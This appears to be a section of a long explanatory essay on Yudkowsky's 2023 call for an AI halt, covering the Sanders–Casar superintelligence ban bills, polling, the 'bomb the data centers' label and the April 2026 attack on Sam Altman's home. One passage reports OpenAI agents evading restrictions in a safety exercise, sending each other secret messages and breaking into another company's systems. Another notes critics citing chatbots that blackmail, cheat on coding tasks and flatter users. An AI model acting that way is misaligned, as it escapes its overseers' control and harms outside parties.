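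Nine House members, about 2% of the chamber, cosponsored Ocasio-Cortez's version of the AI data center moratorium bill. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had already described the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders went much further in September 2026. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

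*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a low bar for superintelligence, because most people would call a system that did only that AGI. The bill also covers what it calls precursor characteristics, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include being able to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A strict regulator could probably find at least one of these in systems that companies already had.

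During the House bill's pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or release new ones. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill's threshold for a covered system is 10²⁵ operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. MIRI's draft treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁴, so the bill would let a company use ten times as much computing power before the pause applied.

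Of the measures introduced in Congress, the pause is the closest to Yudkowsky's halt. It would apply to training itself, and each year officials could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, though they could also raise it. But the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. Casar stressed that it would not stop all AI, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would bind only the United States, though the new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

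A small minority of AI company employees supported the bill, which would ban the superintelligence their employers were trying to build. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that people shouldn't be playing such games. By contrast, an AI developer had complained in 2023 that the essay made people in the industry out to be monsters.

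The bill's prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had introduced the House bill with Casar, called for putting a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Her party has not adopted that agenda. The bills were still in committee, and if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Trump could also veto a bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

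### The resistance

The Trump administration opposed slowing AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". At the UN in September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that the United States would stay ahead of China. CBS News reported a few days later that he had said the country would not put on the brakes.

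Trump's administration did recognize some risks. His Executive Order 14409 includes measures on threats to national security, though it rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing a model. In late September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies promised at the White House to police themselves. Roll Call reports that Casar responded to voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk by saying that no other industry works this way.

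The main argument against a pause is still that China would keep developing AI. Some people in the technology industry told Casar they objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Yudkowsky shares this worry about a halt in only one country, but most of his opponents conclude that the United States should keep going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Pekingnology in its account of Sanders's panel, said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

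Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", sat down with Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiated a nuclear treaty. This is a fair answer to anyone who says rivals can't cooperate, but both leaders already had large arsenals and each knew fairly well what the other had. With AI, each side would be giving up something it had not built yet, and compliance would be harder to check.

Other critics objected that a halt could sacrifice AI's benefits. After Ansari's post, someone who said they had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because research using AI might save their life. A broad pause on advanced models could take that chance away, though a permanent ban on superintelligence that exempted narrower medical systems might not.

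Not everyone who wants stricter rules supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". From the left, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype, treated Sanders's panel as the latest step in his "descent into doomerism". Axios summarizes a related argument, that talk of an apocalypse is hype for the industry and distracts from the harm AI does to people now. This argument has some force against companies that advertise how dangerous their products are, but less against a bill that would imprison their executives.

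### What do polls show?

On 3 April 2023, days after the essay appeared, the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults about the six-month letter and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development; 69% did and 13% didn't. Later that month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans about a pause on AI research and found 51% in favor. The 18-point gap is far too big to be chance, since the margin of error for a sample of 2,444 is about two points. Wording and context probably explain most of it, and many respondents can't have had firm views on a subject they had only just heard about.

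Polls about superintelligence came later, and groups that favor restrictions commissioned some of the best known. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, 60% favored a ban on AI smarter than humans. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its October 2025 statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Five percent wanted it developed as fast as possible.

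| Date | Pollster | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | More than 20,000 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% for, 13% against |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | A pause on AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | A ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% for |
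| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until proven safe |

The last result combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who only want proof of safety first. Yudkowsky and Altman would presumably both be content with real proof. An indefinite, worldwide halt is also a bigger commitment than a pause on "some kinds" of AI, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against what they might lose by it, such as new medicines or a lead over China. The polls are good evidence that most people don't want a race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they support any particular way of stopping one.

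By 2026 pollsters were asking more about data centers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (June 2026) reports that 49% supported a moratorium on building new ones and 16% opposed it, while 27% took neither side and 8% were unsure. This is a strong result for the idea behind Sanders's first bill, but the figures offer less evidence of support for his reasons.

People were even less keen on having a data center near them. A Gallup survey conducted from 2 to 18 March found that seven in ten opposed one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (The Washington Times, 2026). Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% opposition in a survey of more than 3,200 adults.

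The best evidence suggests that the backlash against data centers does not reflect public support for a halt on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a nearby data center rose from 49% to 61% within months, while people's views on regulating AI and their expectations of how it would affect the country hardly changed. If fear of AI were driving the backlash, those answers should have changed too. Tom's Hardware attributes the backlash mainly to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. Voters with these objections might be satisfied if the data center were built in another state, without the halt Yudkowsky proposes.

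None of these polls included a question about military enforcement. Support for a ban doesn't show support for an airstrike, since many people favor laws they wouldn't go to war over. A useful question would describe the treaty, the failed diplomacy and the risk of retaliation before asking whether to attack. Until pollsters ask such a question, claims that the public would accept the airstrike or be horrified by it are guesses.

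### Nobody took up the airstrike

Sanders and Casar wanted to stop anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, so, like Yudkowsky, they faced the problem of what to do about a country that refuses. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls", but doesn't mention military force.

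At home, their bill relies on force as other laws do. People who recklessly break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the release calls the "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or shut down. Yudkowsky's point that a ban rests on force applies to all of these measures, but the people affected would live under the law being enforced.

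Sanders's comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev also does not cover the hard case, a country that refuses to join. The treaty they signed in 1987 let each side inspect the other's missile sites but gave neither any right to attack a country that stayed out. It worked while it lasted because both governments wanted it. Yudkowsky included an airstrike in his proposal because he thought some government would eventually oppose a halt on AI.

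Politicians had good reasons to avoid the question of military enforcement. There is no treaty yet, so nobody has to decide how to enforce one, and a senator who talked about bombing data centers would be asked about little else. They might also disagree with Yudkowsky that a ban needs a threat of war behind it. Their silence could have any of these causes. The people who have discussed strikes on AI projects in public, such as Hendrycks and his colleagues or Stokes, have been researchers, executives and former officials rather than anyone now responsible for ordering a strike.

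### How much of this came from the essay?

Politicians moved closer to some of Yudkowsky's positions after 2023, but much else changed in the same period. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He and Bengio both said that recent chatbots had changed their minds about how soon machines might surpass people, and both could judge those systems without Yudkowsky's magazine essay. The models also kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day in September 2026 when Sanders announced his ban, and the company's president thought the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

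In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions during a safety exercise, exchanged secret messages and broke into another company's systems. Sanders quoted some of the messages when he announced the bill, including "We should obey collective". His office also said in a press release that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies. Sanders could therefore cite evidence, as the TIME essay could not, that companies were already losing control of weaker systems.

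In a letter, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, along with similar commitments from Meta and OpenAI, and accused the companies of betraying them. People can accept that companies should keep their commitments without having any opinion about extinction, which makes this argument very different from Yudkowsky's.

The findings in Sanders's data center bill quote the six-month letter at length, as well as the October 2025 statement and several executives, including Musk and Amodei. They don't mention Yudkowsky or his TIME essay, in which he refused to sign the letter. Sanders may have left him out because he was controversial, so the omission doesn't prove that the essay had no influence. But the documented connection is to the letter rather than the essay.

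Only Yudkowsky has claimed a direct link, and he connects the export ban to a conversation he had with politicians, probably two or three years after the essay. They may have asked for his opinion because the essay or the book had made him famous, or because he had started working on the problem long before most of the people Sanders quotes. If his account is right, his private explanation of why AI development could escape a national ban had more effect on a bill than his call in TIME for military enforcement is known to have had.

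## How did "bomb the data centers" become a label for AI safety?

Headline writers came up with versions of "bomb the data centers" within days of the TIME essay, which does not contain the phrase. In 2026 Yudkowsky was still complaining that people attributed similar words to him. By then, critics often used the idea to describe the whole movement he came from.

### The first headlines

Futurism headlined its early report on the essay "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI", with a joke underneath about making enemies of AI. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that worries about threats to human survival, reposted the report as *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*.

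Futurism's report was more accurate than its headline. It quoted the airstrike sentence correctly, including the condition about a country outside the agreement. But it left out the essay's call for multinational agreements and referred to the proposed rules as "anti-AI sanctions". It also said Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was the Futurism writer's phrase, not Yudkowsky's.

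The idea soon spread to other languages. Gianluca Riccio, writing in Italian on the website of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, reported that an expert thought the only way to stop AI was to "bombardare i data center" (bomb the data centers), though Yudkowsky had proposed this as a last resort. Riccio was probably working from Futurism's report, since he named the same three signatories of the six-month letter in the same order (Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Andrew Yang).

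Solana turned the idea into a slogan in early April 2023 with a Pirate Wires piece titled *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. The bracketed words mocked people in the technology industry who, he thought, had not objected to the proposal because fearing AI had become a way to look clever. He traced the fear to "a very niche subculture of Bay Area zealots", particularly the rationalist community, so the phrase already referred to a group as well as an essay.

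Solana also quoted the original sentence, then repeated "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals. He had clearly noticed the word "rogue", which his title left out, but he seems to have found it ridiculous rather than important. He was wrong to claim that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot". GPT-4 had been out for two weeks when the essay appeared, and Yudkowsky was writing about what might come after it.

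By 7 April, nine days after the essay, people could joke about bombing data centers without explaining the idea. Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don’t Wear Fedoras* (2023) had the subtitle "Should we bomb the GPU clusters?" and a computer-generated picture of a bomber dropping hats.

Other publications were brief and accurate. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* used Yudkowsky's own words in the headline, even though its readers run the kind of buildings he was talking about. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." That sentence leaves out the treaty, but "may have to" and "rogue" indicate a last resort against somebody who breaks a rule. Futurism's headline would have been much fairer with the word "rogue" added.

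### What the phrase leaves out

The table compares the slogan with the passage that Yudkowsky wrote.

| | The TIME essay | "Bomb the data centers" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, "by airstrike" | Not stated |
| The treaty | "Immediate multinational agreements" come first | Missing |
| The target | "A rogue datacenter" | Data centers in general |
| The condition | A country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster in defiance of the ban | Missing |

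Replacing "airstrike" with "bomb" changes the meaning, because almost no one but a government can carry out an airstrike, while anyone with explosives can bomb a building. Yudkowsky wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he had obviously not meant "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one data center while all the others kept running.

The word "the" in the slogan also misrepresents Yudkowsky's proposal. He wanted governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters and to be willing to destroy any that were built in defiance of the ban. "Bomb the data centers" merges these two demands into a plan to blow up the buildings that companies were already using, which he had never proposed.

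Yudkowsky's sentence is less clear than he believes. He wrote in 2026 that even out of context it should be obvious that he meant state force used to protect a ban that was already working. Someone who saw only the words "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" would probably guess that a government would carry out the strike. But they could not tell that there was a treaty, or whether the operator had broken a law, stolen chips or lost control of an AI.

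In 2023, a LessWrong commenter wrote, "Simpler messages move faster than more nuanced messages", and objected to people going out of their way to spread simple and wrong ones.

### From a headline to a description

In a later article about a Bloomberg interview, Futurism introduced Yudkowsky as a provocateur "who has previously called for bombing machine learning data centers" and added that his new prediction of doom was "pretty in character". This time it did not quote his essay or mention a treaty. Futurism used the bombing claim, previously a headline about that essay, to tell readers what sort of person he was.

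Marc Andreessen did something similar to a larger group in June 2023. The demands he attributed to believers in killer AI ranged from a ban on development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". His wording is better than Futurism's in that "military" makes it clear that a state would act, but worse in that it turns nuclear war from a risk Yudkowsky would accept into a demand. By making the airstrikes one end of a range, Andreessen also grouped people with much milder demands with Yudkowsky.

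That made the association useful in fights over laws that had nothing to do with airstrikes. The best-known fight in 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over certain disasters. It would not have banned any training runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

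One of the bill's sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that the bill came from an illusion of existential risk pushed by a handful of deluded think tanks. Like the "bomb the data centers" label, his remark described the people behind the bill instead of what it would require, though he didn't mention bombs. Other opponents objected to the text itself, for example because it might make developers liable for what strangers did with freely released models. Wiener could answer that objection by amending the bill, but no amendment would have changed who his supporters were.

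### The reviews of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the proposal but adds the word "conventional." Several hostile reviewers cited the proposal, though not always accurately.

In *The end is nigh*, the Spectator reviewer James Ball (2025) wrote that under the plan, nuclear powers would track all AI research and "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices". He thought the plan stood "a huge chance" of starting a thermonuclear war and so "saving AI the job". That forecast is his own, and a reasonable one for a critic to make. His description makes clear that states would act, and he sensibly asked whether the superpowers would trust each other to keep their commitments. But he left out that the plan also included cyberattacks and sabotage, and that countries could still do a good deal of computing under supervision.

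Reason was just as hostile but much more careful. Its review described the proposal accurately, including the international coalition, the word "rogue" and the exact list of methods, then called it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Most of the review was about the authors' reasoning. It argued that they define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, and so assume from the start that any very intelligent machine will try to take control. It pointed out that Google Maps can predict how long a drive will take but can't drive the car.

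Another hostile reviewer wrote that the book had "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". "This time" wrongly implies an earlier call for nuclear strikes. The remark is also misleading about the book, which includes conventional strikes and accepts that they might lead to nuclear war. The reviewer thought the book was an attempt to make Yudkowsky look respectable, and presented him as one of the intellectual founders of the AI industry, with early money from the investor Peter Thiel. Andreessen had used the same supposed proposal to attack him as the industry's enemy.

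Even people on Yudkowsky's side were using the shorter wording by then. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book ought to be a wake-up call about AI but was a chore to read, and criticized its talk of bombing data centers. A sympathizer presumably used the phrase as shorthand, not to mislead anyone, but its use by sympathizers makes it harder for Yudkowsky to blame it entirely on his enemies.

The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, described the proposal mostly accurately but named the wrong source. After explaining the moratorium, it reported that Yudkowsky had argued in a recent New York Times op-ed that air strikes on "rogue data centres" were morally justifiable. The piece was almost certainly his TIME essay. By this stage, writers could repeat the proposal without having read the original, and whether they kept the word "rogue" was partly a matter of chance.

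### Did critics invent a quotation?

Yudkowsky made his main complaint in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026. He wrote that people misquoted him as calling for "b*mbing datacenters", which were "two words I did not utter", and that another invented quotation had him calling for "nuking datacenters". He added the asterisk himself, perhaps so that nobody could say he had written the phrase. He accused some accelerationists, though not all, of lying.

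He says that when he challenged these people, they answered that he had "pretty much said that" and that the difference didn't matter. He says he replied that if the difference was worth lying about, it must be important.

Yudkowsky is right that he didn't write those words in TIME, and anyone who quoted them as his was wrong. But none of the articles described above did that. Futurism, Solana, Ball and the others paraphrased him, and a paraphrase can be unfair without being a fabrication. Solana came closest to blurring quotation and paraphrase. In a list of what he called the essay's "essential prescriptions", he put a real quotation about governments and militaries near his own loose summary, "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters". A hurried reader might have taken both for Yudkowsky's words.

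Quotation marks also cause confusion, because writers put them around slogans that people repeat as well as around words that somebody said. Someone who calls a person a "bomb the data centers" type in a post may not mean to quote anyone, but a reader who knows nothing about the essay will probably assume the phrase is a quotation.

The critics are also partly right. An airstrike is a kind of bombing, and Yudkowsky did want governments to be willing to carry one out on a data center. The words "be willing to" don't give him much of a defense, because he had also written that he saw little moral difference between threatening a strike and carrying it out. "Bombing a data center" accurately describes what would happen to one building if everything else had failed, but it is a poor description of his policy, which was mostly a treaty, a register of chips and a limit on computing power.

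"Nuking" can't be defended as a harsher word for what Yudkowsky proposed, because using nuclear weapons is a different act, and he had rejected it within two days of the essay's publication. Vice made this mistake in 2023, and anyone who repeated it in 2025 had even less excuse.

His retort about lying has some force against people who keep using the short version after being corrected. If the treaty and the word "rogue" made no difference, they could restore both without weakening their point. The retort has less force against a headline writer with room for ten words, who may just have wanted clicks.

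### How the label works in an argument

The label is useful partly because it lets critics treat one man as representative of a whole group. Ball introduced Yudkowsky as a key thinker for effective altruism and the rationalists, then mentioned two people Yudkowsky's fiction had inspired. One was Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the center of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business. The other was "Ziz", an activist whose followers are accused in connection with several killings. Neither has any bearing on whether an AI treaty could work, but a reader who has just read about a fraud and a supposed cult will be more inclined to believe that the idea of airstrikes came from the same kind of thinking.

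People disagree about whether Yudkowsky represents AI safety. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that the community has no standard text but does have "a central figure", and that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is the nearest thing to a canonical case. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who found the argument for doom fairly convincing objected to the essay, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares were "widely known to be eccentric" and that others had made the case better. Another commenter, who admired the essay, agreed that refuting the book would not refute the views of everyone in AI safety.

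The label also lets people avoid discussing whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky thought his critics had concluded that AI couldn't kill everyone because believing it could might lead somebody to use terrible methods. He pointed out that they would be right only if nothing can be much more intelligent than a human being or if controlling such a thing will turn out to be easy, and that disliking airstrikes is no evidence for either.

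This is a good reply to anyone who treats the slogan as a refutation. But the slogan can more modestly help readers who can't judge the technical argument and have to decide how far to trust the person making it. His willingness to risk a nuclear war to stop a training run is relevant to that decision, because it suggests either that he has seen something very frightening or that his judgment is bad.

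Barnett and his coauthors criticize the book without using the label or mentioning airstrikes, though they strongly oppose Yudkowsky. They founded Mechanize, a startup that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, which is nearly the opposite of what he wants. They argue that the misbehavior the book cites as evidence of alien motives, such as chatbots blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks or flattering users, is all recognizably human. They expect AI systems to go through a long stage of being powerful but still beatable, so they think engineers will be able to make AI safer by releasing it, finding faults and fixing them. They also complain that the book's theory makes no predictions that anyone could test on today's systems.

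These claims can be answered, and some forum members tried, but the label prevents that sort of exchange. Barnett and colleagues had argued that training gives engineers far more precise control than evolution had, because it adjusts every number in a network while evolution can only change genes. One reader replied that the control is much cruder than it sounds, because the adjustments all come from a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure.

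Much of the rest of the discussion was about money. One commenter found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its authors ran an AI company. Someone replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. A participant who had recommended the essay regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with its substance. Evidently, people who worry about AI also dismiss arguments without addressing them, and "they're in it for the money" makes this as easy as "they want to bomb data centers" does.

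Yudkowsky's manner may also explain why opponents feel little obligation to be fair to him. One forum member thought Yudkowsky routinely showed contempt even for people trying to help, and that it was nearly impossible to engage with him without getting angry.

### The case for using it

The best argument for the label is Yudkowsky's prominence in the field, which he helped to found. He introduced DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Sam Altman credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Reason adds that his way of thinking about AI safety became highly influential among wealthy technology donors. Opponents of a movement are entitled to bring it up when its best-known thinker proposes military strikes in a national magazine.

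He has not withdrawn the proposal either. It appears in the 2025 book, in MIRI's draft treaty and in his 2026 post. Each version adds conditions but still calls for force as a last resort, so it is fair for reporters to keep asking about it.

The argument about his allies is weaker, but it has some merit. Solana complained in 2023 that most industry leaders had excused the proposal as somewhat excessive but pointing in the right direction. Some people inside the movement did object. An Effective Altruism Forum member asked readers to imagine Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a local disease, and being bombed by countries whose treaty it had never signed. This member thought the lesson of Bankman-Fried's fraud was that people shouldn't do wrong things for a good cause. But these objections were mostly in forum posts that outsiders never saw. When better-known sympathizers such as William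 MacAskill and Buck Shlegeris criticized the 2025 book, they focused on its near-certainty about extinction.

Silence is still poor evidence of agreement. Reason, though critical, conceded that few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals. Some of those who kept quiet probably thought the airstrike too unlikely to be worth a quarrel with a colleague, and others work on problems where it never comes up, such as testing models for security flaws.

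The label is therefore fair when a critic applies it to Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI, provided the critic mentions the treaty and says that the targets would be "rogue" data centers. Critics can also reasonably ask anyone who campaigns for a worldwide halt whether they would support such strikes, because campaigners need some answer about a country that refuses. The label is irrelevant to a bill like SB 1047, which would have required companies to write safety plans and could have been enforced in a California court.

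The label may also be getting harder to understand. When Solana used it, most people had never thought about data centers. By 2026 many Americans opposed them over noise and electricity bills, and some writers were trying to distinguish this opposition from the kind based on AI safety. After the April attack on Altman's home, Freethought Blogs' *It’s going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) sympathized with people who disliked data centers for their effects on the environment and privacy, and contrasted this "rational opposition" with "crackpots with bizarre paranoid fantasies".

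## What changed after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026?

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". Critics of the TIME essay had predicted for three years that talk of extinction would drive someone to violence, and the attack gave them a possible example. However, no court is known to have convicted Moreno-Gama, and the court papers don't show that he had read the essay.

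### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The fullest official account is an FBI agent's affidavit, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. It alleges that Moreno-Gama attacked two neighboring houses belonging to Altman at about 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and that at about 5 a.m. he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The affidavit doesn't name Altman or OpenAI, but both have confirmed they were the targets, according to Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

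The document Moreno-Gama was carrying had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. The second was about the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter urging Altman to redeem himself if he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version of the document to people at his former college that day.

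Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary devices. US Attorney Craig Missakian said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

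The state charges are more serious. The San Francisco District Attorney charged him with two counts of attempted murder, arson, attempted arson and several other offenses, and alleges that he traveled from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets (*Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026).

His public defender, Diamond Ward, disputes the charges and the motive. She called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and accused prosecutors of exploiting a mentally ill young man to please a billionaire. Newsday (2026) reports that she said her client had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and that a judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

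In June the police were still considering whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The case had not reached trial in July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution). Ward said she was not pursuing diversion for now, and that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

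Two other shootings that month were separate incidents. Early on 12 April, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home, and police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. The other was a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had backed a data center. Neither is evidence of Moreno-Gama's motives, and people who count all three incidents as one wave of violence by AI doomers are assuming a connection that nobody has shown.

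### His contact with AI safety groups

The suspect's best-documented contact is with PauseAI, an advocacy group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said the suspect had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there. The group denied that he was one of its activists, and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports PauseAI's claim that he had no other involvement with the group.

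PauseAI said none of the 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence, though one was "ambiguous". This may have been the suspect's post of 3 December 2025, which Fortune (2026) quotes: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone could write that before joining a march, but it reads very differently given the attack he allegedly carried out four months later.

eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reported that the suspect used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist" on the server and called AI development "a race to the grave". A LessWrong reader had used the same *Dune* reference in 2023 to make a point about probabilities, so the alias alone is not a sign of a violent plan. The Next Web (2026) reported that he had also been writing on Substack since January about his fear of extinction.

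One LessWrong commenter had heard that PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had each explicitly rejected the suspect's open interest in violence. This is hearsay, and it is slightly at odds with PauseAI's account that his messages contained no explicit calls for violence.

None of this establishes that Moreno-Gama had read the TIME essay. The affidavit and both prosecutors' announcements mention neither the essay nor Yudkowsky. Moreno-Gama was 16 or 17 when it came out, and by the time he joined PauseAI's server he could have found the same prediction in many other places. He had very probably come across Yudkowsky's ideas in some form, since he had spent two years around people who want to pause AI. But the phrase "impending extinction" is now too common to trace to one magazine article.

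### Who got the blame?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, people started asking her about a man who had attacked Altman's house. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack that day.

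The harshest accusation was that believing AI will almost certainly kill everyone leads logically to violence. *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* made this accusation and cited the TIME essay as proof. The implied argument is that preventing extinction is worth nearly any sacrifice, and one executive's life is a small sacrifice compared with eight billion. On this view, people who hold the belief and stay peaceful are either insincere or haven't thought it through.

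The argument also needs the premises that attacking somebody would prevent the extinction and that no moral rule forbids it. The TIME essay gives some support to the second, because Yudkowsky was willing to risk a nuclear war, which is much worse than anything Moreno-Gama is accused of. It doesn't support the first, because the airstrike in the essay was meant to protect a worldwide halt from the one country breaking it, and there was no halt for a fire at Altman's gate to protect.

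If someone argues that violence is the rational conclusion from believing AI could cause extinction, the reasoning itself needs an answer. The fact that hardly any believers are violent shows only how people behave. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey took the chance of extinction seriously, and most of them presumably went back to work on AI, but someone who thinks violence is rational can reply that those researchers are being irrational.

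Others put the responsibility on AI executives. Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If warning people about extinction is incitement, his warnings count too. A frightened reader might even be angrier at someone who builds a technology after saying it could kill everyone than at someone who wants it banned.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to blame only the critics, but it is a poor explanation of the attack, since nothing public shows that Altman's warnings influenced Moreno-Gama any more than Yudkowsky's did. It can also turn into a suggestion that Altman deserved to be attacked.

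Altman himself was fairly restrained. Hours after the attack he published a blog post with a photo of his husband and their toddler, saying he hoped it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". He didn't say that fear of extinction leads to violence, which would have been odd given that he has warned of extinction himself. His request is ambiguous, though, because toning down the rhetoric could mean dropping insults or dropping the claim that AI might kill everyone.

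### Yudkowsky's answer

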